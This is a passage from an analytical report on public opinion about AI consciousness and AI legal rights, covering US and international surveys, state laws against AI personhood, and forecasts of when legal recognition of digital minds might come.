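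A multi-country survey by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) found far larger gaps. In Arabic-speaking regions, between 93% and 100% of respondents agreed that they would always see AI as a "well-oiled machine" and did not believe in its consciousness, compared with 19% to 22% in southern Europe.

Gaps of more than 70 points are rare in opinion research, and these probably exaggerate the real difference. A small group is much more likely than a large one to agree unanimously. The statement also combines a metaphor with a belief, so some respondents who were sure that AI is not conscious might have disagreed because they disliked the metaphor. Translation and people's readiness to agree with statements may also differ between regions. Italians in the 2008 study saw hardly any emotion in robots, which is some evidence against the idea that southern Europeans have always been unusually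 open to machine minds. However, robots in 2008 were very different from chatbots that can hold a conversation.

CIP's results are still a reason not to generalize from American figures to the rest of the world. But they concern consciousness rather than rights, and the evidence from East Asia is especially thin, so countries cannot yet be ranked by how willing their people are to protect AI.

### Could the issue become partisan or religious?

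Caviola writes in Down To Earth that the issue of AI consciousness does not yet belong to any political or ideological group, and the party figures from the June poll support this. He thinks it could become as divisive as abortion or climate change, particularly if parties or religious leaders take strong positions.

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* found that many people gave the more advanced AIs very low ratings, while many others gave them very high ones. As of June 2026, there was no sign that these two groups were dividing along party lines.

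Undecided people are the most likely to follow a party's lead. In the June poll, 12% of voters were unsure. If that share was the same in both parties, and all the undecided Democrats decided to favour rights while the undecided Republicans decided to oppose them, support would be 23% among Democrats and 11% among Republicans. A larger gap would require people who already have an opinion to change it, which is quite possible because few have thought about the subject for long. The parties could just as easily take the opposite positions, since the current figures don't indicate which would support rights.

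Politicians have little to gain for now from speaking up for AI, because large majorities of both parties' voters reject legal rights for it. Religious leaders have other reasons to speak, because claims that machines are conscious bear on their traditions' teachings about the soul. Catholic philosophers have already discussed AI consciousness in connection with a recent papal encyclical on AI. A church could strengthen its members' doubts by declaring conscious machines impossible, or it could increase sympathy for AIs by urging kindness towards them, even among people who think machines feel nothing.

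## How public opinion does and does not become law

No AI system is a legal person under current US law, and most Americans want to keep it that way. This agreement between law and public opinion does not show that either caused the other, or that the law would change if opinion did.

An opinion usually has to meet several conditions before it becomes a statute. People must hold it steadily, or politicians have no reason to expect it to last until the next election. They must care enough to vote, donate or complain about it. An organised group or a party has to turn it into a bill, and the bill has to survive opposition from whoever would lose by it. The percentage of people who agree with a survey statement does not measure any of these conditions.

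National support for AI rights barely changed between the first two AIMS waves, although individuals may have changed their minds in opposite directions. Answers shift easily when researchers reword the question, as happened with slaughterhouse bans, or show people a short message first. A politician would take a large risk by assuming that everyone who supports AI rights in a survey will vote accordingly.

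### How often policy follows opinion

The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies of how public opinion affects policy in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003). Opinion affected policy in about three quarters of the cases tested, and it had more effect on issues that the public cared about. The effect remained strong after researchers took account of parties and interest groups. Burstein also warned that the results might not generalise, because researchers can only study issues that pollsters have asked about, and those are mostly issues that were already prominent. Opinion probably has less influence on obscure issues, and the legal status of AI was obscure until recently.

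Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated support for 39 policies in each US state and compared it with the state's law. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time. Opinion still mattered, since states with more support for a policy were more likely to have adopted it.

To see how both can be true, suppose that support for a policy ranges from 40% to 75% across the states, and that legislatures adopt it only where support is above 65%. The legislatures then respond consistently to opinion, but every state where support is between 50% and 65% lacks a law that most of its residents want. In an earlier study, *Gay Rights in the States* (2009), Lax and Phillips found that for some policies a clear supermajority was not enough. Opinion had more influence on policies that received more attention.

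By this standard, support for AI rights is far too low to produce a law. In AIMS, welfare standards for sentient AIs and a ban on developing AI sentience had more support, at around 60% of people who had an opinion. State policy often doesn't match what majorities of that size want, even when people have thought about the issue for years.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined whose views influence federal policy. It used 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in federal policy between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. Gilens and Page compared the views of middle-income Americans with those of people near the top of the income distribution and with the positions of interest groups. Once their model included the rich and the interest groups, middle-income Americans had almost no independent influence. The status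 quo also had a large advantage. Changes favoured by about 80% of the public happened only 43% of the time.

Other political scientists doubt that middle-income Americans are so powerless. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that the middle and the rich agreed on about 90% of the same proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Bashir (2015) argued that Gilens and Page's method could miss the middle's influence when the two groups' views are so similar. Enns (2015) pointed out that the proposals most popular with the middle are usually also the most popular with the rich. Policy can therefore end up roughly where the middle wants it even if politicians listen only to the rich.

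For AI, the advantage of the status quo probably matters more than this dispute. None of the surveys so far shows a large disagreement between rich and middle-income Americans about AI rights. Anyone who wanted to create such rights would have to overcome both inertia and opposition from the businesses that would pay for them. Caviola notes in Down To Earth that protecting AI welfare could limit how companies train and use their systems, at a cost to consumers and investors. Companies that expect to lose money have a strong reason to lobby, while voters who mildly favour AI welfare have little reason to act.

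### Whether supporters would act

In the main 2023 AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues found that 35.6% of people with an opinion "would consider joining a public demonstration" against the mistreatment of sentient AIs. If about 15% had no opinion, this is roughly 30% of all US adults, or nearly 80 million people. The Women's March of January 2017, one of the largest protests in American history, drew roughly 3 to 5 million. A protest for AIs would be about as large if one in twenty of those nearly 80 million people attended.

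Most Americans don't believe that any sentient AI exists, so the absence of such protests doesn't prove that these people misjudged what they would do. The supplementary survey is a better test because its version of the statement did not require sentience. In that survey, 29.3% said they would consider demonstrating against the mistreatment of AIs, which could include the chatbots they already use, and no mass protest on behalf of chatbots has followed. But agreeing to "consider" something doesn't commit anyone to doing it, and many respondents had probably never heard of anyone mistreating an AI.

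In the supplement, 29.8% agreed that AI welfare is among the most important social issues, while 72.4% agreed that AI safety is one of the world's most important issues. Both figures are probably too high, since people readily agree with such statements, but the comparison is useful because the same people answered both questions. A legislator who wants to be seen acting on AI would find more than twice as many voters interested in safety as in AI welfare, and many of the voters interested in safety might see rights for AI as a danger.

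Still, people can support a law without otherwise acting on the opinion behind it. Anthis and colleagues point out that many people vote for recycling mandates although few recycled before the law required it. Similarly, someone who would never march for AI welfare, or pay more for a chatbot from a company that took it seriously, might vote for an AI welfare law. The AIMS answers are therefore a poor guide to how many activists the cause would have, but they may be a somewhat better guide to a referendum. A referendum could still differ from the survey, because opponents would have months to campaign and the survey's respondents heard no arguments against the proposals.

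### The gap between opinion and law on animals

Animals are the closest comparison with decades of data. Gallup has repeatedly asked Americans to choose between three views of how people should treat animals. In 2015, 32% said animals deserve the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, up from 25% in 2003 and 2008. Another 62% said animals deserve some protection but humans may still use them, and only 3% said animals need little protection. A tendency to agree with survey statements cannot easily explain these answers, because respondents had to choose between the views.

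US law gives farm animals far less than the 32% say they want. The federal Animal Welfare Act does not cover animals raised for food. The federal law on humane slaughter excludes chickens, and many state cruelty laws exempt common farming practices. Some of the 62% may be content with this, but the law often fails to provide even the modest protection that group favours.

People also perceive a gap between the legal protection they want and the protection they think exists. US respondents in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* wanted the law to protect corporations far less than they thought it does, and animals far more. They put animals' current protection at only 41 out of 100. This would be expected if organisation matters more than sympathy, since corporations can hire lobbyists and threaten to move jobs elsewhere, while animals depend on humans who care about them. However,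 the ratings of current protection reflect only people's beliefs, which may be far from the truth.

Campaigners for farm animals have had some of their largest successes by putting specific practices to a popular vote. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small enclosures. Many of those voters had presumably been buying such products. Ballot initiatives let campaigners avoid the legislature, where farming interests are well represented. Not every state allows them.

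Caviola, Sebo and Birch argue that the psychological, social and economic factors that shape people's views of animal consciousness will also shape their views of AI. If they are right, concern is likely to be uneven. People could become attached to companion chatbots, as they are to dogs, while ignoring systems that do office work out of sight.

Caviola adds in Down To Earth that people generally agree that pigs feel pain but disagree strongly about how to treat them. Proof that an AI could suffer would therefore not settle how the law should treat it. AI is also further from protection than pigs, because most of the public does not yet accept that a machine can feel.

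AI may have better prospects for legal protection than farmed animals in one respect. Meat producers have depended on using animals for generations, while the AI industry is young and its companies do not all take the same position. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain". A meat company would be unlikely to volunteer similar doubts about its pigs. But Anthropic could still oppose a law that raised its costs.

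### State laws against AI personhood

American legislators who have considered legal status for AI have mostly tried to rule it out. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, which summarises a report on this legislation, counts bills in twelve states since 2022. Four of those states have passed laws. The table gives the main examples.

| State | Year | Main provision | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | 2022 | Bars personhood for AI, animals, objects and "environmental elements" | Law |
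| North Dakota | 2023 | Defines "person" for the state's statutes | Law |
| Utah | 2024 | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI, animals and nature | Law, challenged in court |
| Missouri | 2025 | Declares AI "non-sentient"; bars personhood and marriage | Not law by September 2026 |
| Ohio | 2025 | Declares AI nonsentient; bars personhood, marriage, property and business leadership | In committee in August 2026 |
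| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person" | Law |
| Oklahoma | 2026 | Bars personhood for AI | Passed the House, not law by September 2026 |

The laws differ more than the phrase "personhood ban" suggests. The Idaho statute, which *Idaho Legislation* reprints, is two sentences long, and the second preserves the legal status of companies and municipalities. Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that North Dakota's legislators removed a similar prohibition from their bill before passing it. They left only a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's laws, so it is doubtful that the North Dakota law counts as a fourth ban.

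Some newer bills would also declare that AI is not sentient. Under Missouri's bill, AI systems would be non-sentient "for all purposes under state law", according to the Missouri House of Representatives' summary, *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*. Strohacker's (2025) *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the official analysis of Ohio's bill, describes a similar declaration, along with provisions that would prevent AI systems from bearing liability and require developers to prioritise safety. The Ohio bill was still in a House committee in late August 2026, almost a year after its introduction, according to the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.

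A law against AI personhood doesn't necessarily rule out protecting AIs. Idaho has such a law but could still ban cruelty to lifelike robots, which surveys suggest is the kind of measure the public finds most acceptable. A law declaring that AIs are not sentient would be a bigger obstacle, because legislators would find it hard to justify a ban on making AIs suffer when another state law said they can't suffer.

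These laws mainly restrict judges and officials. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that AI systems had no legal personhood to lose, and that the main effect is to stop courts from recognising it. A later legislature could repeal any of the laws by an ordinary vote, so The Regulatory Review overstates the case when it describes them as closing the question permanently, but it is right that none of them has an expiry date. The Regulatory Review suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Without either, supporters of AI rights would have to overcome the advantage of the status quo to repeal a ban before they could pass anything of their own.

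### Whether public opinion drove the laws

Public opinion about AI can hardly have caused the Idaho law, because the law was not mainly about AI. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told a committee that groups were seeking personhood for non-human entities to limit access to natural resources (Associated Press, *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*, 2022). According to Liebman, Nichols also warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group, said the bill defended the right to own animals, resources and technology.

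The bill also moved too fast for much public debate. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) dates its introduction to 1 March 2022, and LegiScan's *ID H0720* (2022) shows that the House passed it two days later by 50 votes to 17. The governor signed it on 31 March, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

Washington State is a clearer case of legislation that did not start from public demand. In November 2024, voters in Everett approved legal rights for the Snohomish River. Three months later, according to the Regulatory Review, a state legislator responded with a bill that would forbid legal status for many non-human entities. The bill covered AI along with weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. It was a reaction against the Everett vote, whatever people in the rest of the state thought.

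Sponsors of later bills had AI more directly in mind but gave different reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traces the North Dakota law to fears that digital systems would replace human government. In Ohio, Thaddeus Claggett told News From The States that only humans bear the image of God, and that courts must be able to find a human at fault, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer and mentioned people trying to marry AI companions.

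The way the bills spread also suggests that organised politicians were behind them more than voters were. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* reports that many of the bills share nearly identical text, that there is ample evidence of coordination between states, and that almost nobody organised against them. FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025) lists some organised support, in the form of testimony for the Ohio bill from the Alliance for Secure AI. The best-known legal challenge comes from an animal rights group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, which argues that Utah's law violates the separation of powers.

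Without organised opponents, some votes were nearly unanimous. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2. Tennessee's passed by 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The June 2026 poll showed that voters are less united, but a legislator who sided with the 11% who accepted eventual rights or personhood would have gained little, since few of them are likely to base their vote on the issue.

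The votes also crossed party lines. The Oklahoma and Tennessee Houses each have at least 20 Democrats, and with only two votes against, most of those Democrats must have voted for the bills. This fits the June poll, in which Democrats and Republicans were equally unlikely to support AI rights. However, Liebman finds that supporters of the Idaho and Utah laws shared a conservative political and religious outlook, and in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* liberals were more willing than conservatives to protect sentient AI and to count some of it as persons.

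A stronger test would compare the states, as Lax and Phillips did. If opinion drives these laws, they should pass first in the states where most people reject AI rights. No national survey so far is large enough to show this directly, since even the June poll's 2,585 respondents would average only about 52 per state. On the existing evidence, opinion probably made the laws easy to pass but did not lead anyone to propose them.

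Laws could also influence opinion. AFP's *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in October 2026 New York enacted a law forbidding chatbots from producing content that could make a minor believe the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel human emotions. The law is meant to protect children and does not address AI's legal status. But expressing emotions was one of the features that most increased moral concern in the conjoint experiment, so young people who grow up with less emotional chatbots may care less about them.

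### Recognition without public demand

AI could also gain some legal status because it is useful to businesses or courts, even if most people are opposed or indifferent. Companies became legal persons largely because this made it simpler for them to own property, make contracts and face lawsuits, and no mass movement demanded it. Corporate personhood has survived despite being unpopular. Liebman cites state and local resolutions calling for a constitutional amendment to end it, which have not succeeded.

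Legislators have already made small changes of this kind for machines. In 2017 Florida gave delivery robots the rights and duties of pedestrians on sidewalks and crosswalks, but required them to give way to people. Legislators did this so that companies could deliver goods, and they did not have to decide whether the robots deserved moral consideration.

A broader status has been harder to introduce. In February 2017 the full European Parliament adopted a committee's proposal asking the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", so that victims could be compensated when nobody could trace the damage to a particular human's fault. Ordinary Europeans had not been asking for this, and more than 150 experts in law, robotics and other fields opposed it in an open letter in 2018. In 2020 the Parliament declared that AI systems have no legal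 personality.

American courts do not look much more likely to extend legal consideration to AI. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of US decisions that found little support among judges for extending personhood to new kinds of entity. It also describes an essay by the judge Katherine Forrest, who thinks courts might have to consider human-like rights or animal-like protections for an AI that showed evidence of sentience. She thinks corporate personhood would probably be inappropriate for such an AI.

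The practical case for personhood does not depend on sentience. AI Frontiers describes an argument by the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that advanced AIs should be able to own property and make contracts. An AI that pursues goals needs money or computing power, so a court could influence its behaviour by threatening to take them away, even if it feels nothing. But the same rights could help a dangerous AI accumulate wealth, and a company might use an AI with few assets to avoid paying for harm, which many sponsors of the state bills want to prevent.

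Experts can also bring about legal recognition without much public pressure. The UK included octopuses, crabs and lobsters in its 2022 animal sentience law after a team led by Birch reviewed the evidence at the government's request. There had been a campaign for crustaceans, but it was not a mass movement. A similar review might one day persuade a government to protect some AIs, although experts currently disagree much more about machine consciousness than about pain in crabs.

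Businesses may not need a new legal status for AI. AI Frontiers points out that existing exclusion laws do not settle whether a non-person can run a company. If it can, AI agents could control a company that owns property, signs contracts and sues in its own name. The Ohio bill would block this by barring AI systems from leadership positions in businesses. Idaho's law has no such rule, and the legal scholar Linda Halsey has argued that its ban on AI personhood conflicts with the personhood of companies that operate through AI.

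## How fast legal recognition could come

An AI that runs a company might gain some legal standing without anyone voting for it. A right held by the AI itself would probably need more public support than it has now. Past surveys, supporters' ages and expert forecasts each give a rough estimate of how long that support would take to build.

### Extending the AIMS trend

Among US adults with an opinion, support for granting legal rights to sentient AIs was 37.2% in late 2021 and 37.7% in spring 2023. To see how much the half-point rise means, one needs the standard error of the difference between two independent samples:

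$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here p is the share who agreed and n is the number of respondents in each wave. With 1,232 and 1,169 respondents, the standard error of the change is 2.0 points, so its 95% interval runs from −3.4 to +4.4 points. The waves were about 17 months apart, so the interval for the average annual change is −2.4 to +3.1 points.

The real uncertainty is larger because weighting reduced the two samples to the equivalent of 942 and 1,109 people, and the percentage excludes people with no opinion on legal rights, who made up 14.5% in 2021, according to Pauketat. If the same share had no opinion in 2023, the usable samples shrink to about 805 and 950, and the interval widens to between −2.9 and +3.6 points a year.

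The table compares this with other changes in American opinion. The marriage figures come from Gallup, which has asked about same-sex marriage since 1996 and about marriage between Black and white people since 1958.

| Opinion | Period | Change in support | Points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal rights for sentient AIs | 2021 to 2023 | 37.2% to 37.7% | 0.4 (−2.9 to 3.6) |
| Ban on developing AI sentience | 2021 to 2024 | 57.7% to 66% | 2.8 (1.2 to 4.3) |
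| Same-sex marriage | 1996 to 2015 | 27% to 60% | 1.7 |
| Same-sex marriage, fastest stretch | 2009 to 2015 | 40% to 60% | 3.3 |
| Marriage between Black and white people | 1968 to 1997 | 20% to 64% | 1.5 |

The AIMS result is compatible with no change, a slow decline, or a rise as fast as the fastest rise in support for same-sex marriage. If support kept changing at a constant rate, a majority would support legal rights by the end of 2026 at the top of the interval, or in about 2058 at the central estimate. At the bottom of the interval, support would reach zero in about 2036. The June 2026 poll, in which only 11% of voters accepted eventual rights or personhood, makes the 2026 date hard to believe, even though its question was different.

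Pauketat and colleagues warn against reading much into two survey waves. Two Gallup polls on same-sex marriage would have given a misleading trend, because support fell from 46% in 2007 to 40% in 2008, just before its fastest rise on record.

More survey waves would help, but detecting a trend would take years. If support for AI rights were rising by 1.7 points a year, as support for same-sex marriage did between 1996 and 2015, two surveys of the AIMS size would need to be nearly four years apart to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A wave from late 2025 could therefore have just about settled whether support for AI rights was rising that fast.

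Support for a ban on developing sentient AI is the AIMS item that has clearly risen, and Pauketat and colleagues put it at 66% in 2024. Even the low end of the interval implies a rise of more than a point a year, although the higher result in the 2023 supplement makes the size of that rise less certain. So American opinion on AI can shift about as fast as opinion on marriage did, but the shift AIMS has recorded is towards preventing sentient AI. An effective ban would delay legal recognition indefinitely, because there would be no sentient AI to recognise.

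### Waiting for a new generation

Support can also rise without anyone changing their mind, if young people are more supportive than the old people they replace. The Center Square reports that 21% of voters aged 18 to 29 in the June 2026 poll accepted eventual legal rights or personhood for advanced AI, nearly twice the share among all voters.

Suppose that everyone keeps their 2026 opinion for life, that all future 18-year-olds are as supportive as today's under-30s, and that the age mix of the electorate stays the same. If 15% of voters are now under 30, support among the rest must be about 9.2%, since 15% of 21 plus 85% of 9.2 makes 11. Total support in any later year is then:

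$$\text{Support} = 9.2 + 11.8 \times s$$

where s is the share of voters who were under 30 in 2026 or reached voting age afterwards. The table uses round figures for s, based on an electorate somewhat older than the adult population.

| Year | Age of the oldest of today's under-30s | Share from this generation or later | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 29 | 15% | 11.0% |
| 2036 | 39 | 32% | 13.0% |
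| 2046 | 49 | 48% | 14.9% |
| 2056 | 59 | 65% | 16.9% |
| 2066 | 69 | 82% | 18.9% |
| 2076 | 79 | 94% | 20.3% |

On these assumptions, support never reaches a majority. It rises by about 2 points a decade and stops at 21% near the end of the century, when the last of today's over-30s have died. Because of sampling error in the figure for young voters, the ceiling could be anywhere from about 17% to 25%. Support for same-sex marriage rose almost nine times as fast between 1996 and 2015.

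The assumption that people keep their opinions for life is the most doubtful. If young voters are more open to AI rights because they are young, and lose interest as they acquire property and employees, support might not rise at all. A single poll cannot show whether the gap between age groups comes from generation or stage of life. A pollster would have to ask the same question again in ten years and see whether people then in their thirties answered as people in their twenties do now.

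Future generations could also be far more supportive. If today's adults kept their opinions, about 70% of the people who are now children or not yet born would have to favour AI rights for there to be a majority in 2066. That is more than three times the support among today's young voters. It is possible, since these people will grow up with machines nobody can yet describe, but the 2026 poll offers no evidence for it.

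The history of same-sex marriage suggests that generational replacement may matter less than people changing their minds. Between 2009 and 2015, about 25 million Americans turned 18 and about 15 million adults died, out of roughly 230 million adults. Even if all the new adults had supported same-sex marriage and all those who died had opposed it, support would have risen from 40% to only about 49%, but it rose to 60%. Apart from a small contribution from immigration, at least half of the increase must therefore have come from people who were adults throughout.

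People could change their minds about AI for several reasons. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues expect belief in AI consciousness to grow as AI systems become more advanced and human-like. They cite a 2023 poll by The Verge, a technology news site, in which 56% expected people to form emotional bonds with AI and 35% were willing to do so themselves if they felt lonely. They also cite an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which a short conversation with a language model increased people's moral concern for digital humans. The researchers had instructed the model to argue that harming a digital human is as bad as harming an ordinary one. Earlier campaigns for legal rights had no equivalent to an AI system that can argue for its own side with millions of people at once.

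Stories about AI may also affect how soon legal recognition comes. In the first AIMS wave, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who read or watched more about AI scored differently on five of the six indices of moral consideration, while owning a robot or AI device made no significant difference. People who already care about AI may seek out stories about it, which could explain the result. If the stories themselves cause the differences, a popular film could change attitudes more than a decade of generational change.

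Fernandez and colleagues also describe forces that could slow recognition. People who depend on AI systems as tools have a reason to deny that the systems are conscious, as people have done with animals and with other humans. Expert announcements might not overcome this denial. The public has split over whether to trust experts on climate change and vaccines, and many people may regard consciousness as a mystery that science cannot solve and so see no reason to defer to scientists.

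### What experts expect after the first digital mind

Experts can take such forces into account, at least informally. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about computer systems with subjective experience, which it calls digital minds. The participants included digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers, social scientists and seven professional forecasters. They considered only systems that could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human.

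For the questions on public reaction, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to describe the world ten years after its creation. The first three rows of the table give predicted shares of human adults in countries where digital minds exist, and the last row gives the probability of an event. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers.

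| Ten years after the first digital mind | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believe that digital minds exist | 51 | 60% | 62.5% | 20.1 | 27.5 |
| Favour basic protection from harm | 50 | 50% | 51.7% | 23.8 | 33.5 |
| Favour civil rights as well, such as self-ownership | 50 | 30% | 32.3% | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| Digital minds' rights are among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 50 | 37.5% | 43.5% | 30.6 | 58.8 |

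As in surveys of the public, protection ranked well ahead of civil rights, and only 10% of participants expected a majority to favour civil rights. Participants hardly agreed on politics. The middle half of their answers spans almost 59 points, so very few answers were close to the median of 37.5%.

The predicted support for civil rights is lower than the 37.7% of Americans who already supported legal rights for sentient AIs in 2023, but the experts were not necessarily predicting a decline. The AIMS question concerns AIs that are sentient by definition, while the citizens in the forecast would first have to accept that some real system has experiences. If only people who accept this support rights, the medians imply that half of them would favour civil rights and five in six would favour protection from harm. "Civil rights" may also sound more demanding than "legal rights", which could include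 a right against torture.

The forecast implies a large rise in support from the 2026 poll. If support for rights grew from 11% in 2026 to 30% in 2050, the latest year the experts' assumption allows, it would rise by 0.8 points a year, about four times as fast as generational replacement alone could raise it. The comparison is only rough because the questions are so different, but it shows that the typical expert expected adults to change their minds.

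These forecasts also depend on a digital mind existing. The same experts' median probability of that was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Multiplying the 40% for 2040 by the 37.5% for political attention gives a 15% chance that a digital mind will be created by 2040 and its rights will become a leading political issue within ten years. That could understate the chance of a political dispute, because people can also disagree over the rights of a system that only appears conscious.

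Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. They recruited through research groups on digital minds, academic contacts and AI safety organisations, and about a quarter of the 67 participants skipped the questions on public reaction. It isn't obvious which way the sample biased the forecasts of public opinion. Specialists in digital minds gave the lowest forecasts of public belief, with a median of 55%, compared with 66% among the philosophers and scientists. People who worry that digital minds will be neglected may be inclined to predict it.

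There is also little reason to think anyone is good at this kind of forecast. The Metaculus forecasters predicted less than half the support for legal rights that AIMS found in 2021, even though the survey had already taken place. Caviola and Saad asked participants to predict public opinion at least a decade away, after an event that may never happen. They put more weight on the participants' reasons than on their numerical forecasts.

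Some of those reasons affect how fast recognition could come. One was that digital minds might speak up for themselves. The median participant saw an 80% chance that, within ten years of the first digital mind, at least 10,000 would consistently and without prompting claim to deserve legal protection, and a 70% chance that as many would claim civil rights. But several participants pointed out that companies have strong incentives to train their systems not to make such claims, which would keep the public from hearing them. Others expected richer societies to be more generous, or expected war, job losses and the speed of technological change to draw attention away from the subject. One comment was that the political left might eventually take up the cause but hesitate at first because it distrusts the technology industry.

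Participants also expected the number of digital minds to grow very quickly. Their median forecast was that digital minds would have the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Generational replacement would raise support for AI rights by about one point over the same period. If both figures are roughly right, almost all early digital minds would live under the laws already in place when they arrived.

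Participants forecast what citizens would believe and favour, not when a law would pass. Some noted that protections may lag behind expressed support, as they have for farmed animals.

### When the public thinks AI welfare will matter

Americans surveyed by AIMS have estimated how many years it will be until the welfare of robots and AIs is an important social issue, and their answers vary enormously. In their 2021 report, Pauketat and colleagues write that many respondents put both sentient AI and the importance of its welfare very far in the future, yet 30.3% of respondents with an opinion agreed that AI welfare was already one of the most important social issues in the world.

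The median for this question is easy to misread because, as with the sentience question, it counts "already" as zero and leaves out "never". Suppose that 20 out of 100 people say "already", 25 say within ten years, 25 name a later date and 30 say "never". The median falls within ten years if the "never" group is left out, but among the later dates if it is included. The published method therefore describes only the timing expected by people who think the issue will arrive at all, which makes the public look more impatient than it is.

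The question about sentience has the same flaw. Its median fell from ten years in 2021 to five in 2023, although the change was not statistically significant. Taken literally, the 2023 answer means sentient AI by 2028, but Caviola and Saad's experts gave only a 20% chance of a digital mind by 2030. The US public also seemed much less sure when Dreksler and colleagues asked for probabilities instead of dates. Few people who answer "five years" can be very confident of it.

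People who believe sentient AI is five years away have a reason to want a law now, so their expectations could still affect politics. Judging by Americans' answers to the other AIMS questions, though, they are more likely to want a ban than a law granting rights.

### Whether opinion or law moves first

All these estimates concern opinion, and the law can move before or after it. American marriage law has examples of both.

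Most Americans supported same-sex marriage before it became legal nationwide. Gallup found majority support in 2011 and 60% support in May 2015, a month before the Supreme Court required every state to allow it in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Several states had allowed it much earlier. Massachusetts began marrying same-sex couples in 2004 because of a court ruling, when national support was 42%. Voters in about 30 states responded to such rulings, or tried to prevent them, by adding bans to their state constitutions. The current state laws against AI personhood resemble those bans in timing, since they are also meant to stop courts from recognising something before many people have asked for it.

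The US Supreme Court legalized interracial marriage nationwide before most Americans approved of it. In *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967, the Court struck down the bans that remained in sixteen states. A year later, 20% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between Black and white people. Approval was 48% in the early 1990s, and Gallup did not record a majority until 1997, thirty years after the ruling. By 2021, approval was 94%.

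Legal recognition of AI would have to wait for decades of persuasion if it followed the first example, but if it followed the second, a court could grant it next year against the wishes of most of the public. Together, the two examples therefore barely narrow down the timing, and there are other reasons not to use either to estimate the pace for AI.

Both causes are remembered because they succeeded. In Gallup polls, support for giving animals the same rights as people rose seven points between 2008 and 2015. That is one point a year, not much slower than the rise in approval of interracial marriage, but animals did not get those rights. A fair estimate for AI would have to include causes that gained support but achieved little, as well as those that gained no support.

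The legal route would also be different for an AI. In both marriage cases the Court applied the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects "any person", and nobody disputed that the couples were persons. An AI would have to establish that it is a person before it could use the amendment. That may be possible, because courts have accepted companies as persons for some constitutional purposes.

Opponents of same-sex marriage lost little when gay couples married, and many changed their minds after learning that a friend or relative was gay. Owners of AI systems, however, could lose money and control if those systems gained a legal right. Companion chatbots might change some users' minds the way a gay friend or relative did, but a company can alter a chatbot's personality overnight or train it to deny having feelings.

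The question about marriage also stayed much the same as opinion changed, since respondents in 1996 and 2015 had the same institution in mind. People who answer a survey about "AI" in 2040 will be thinking of systems that did not exist in 2021, so support could rise because the machines have become more convincing, even if people have not become more generous.

Legal recognition could also be withdrawn. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that if AIs gained nearly the same status as humans, competition for resources could turn people against them and lead to the repeal of their rights. But support for both kinds of marriage kept growing for years after the Court's rulings, perhaps because people saw that little harm had followed. Whether support for AI rights also grew would depend on how the first systems with rights behaved and who had to pay for them.
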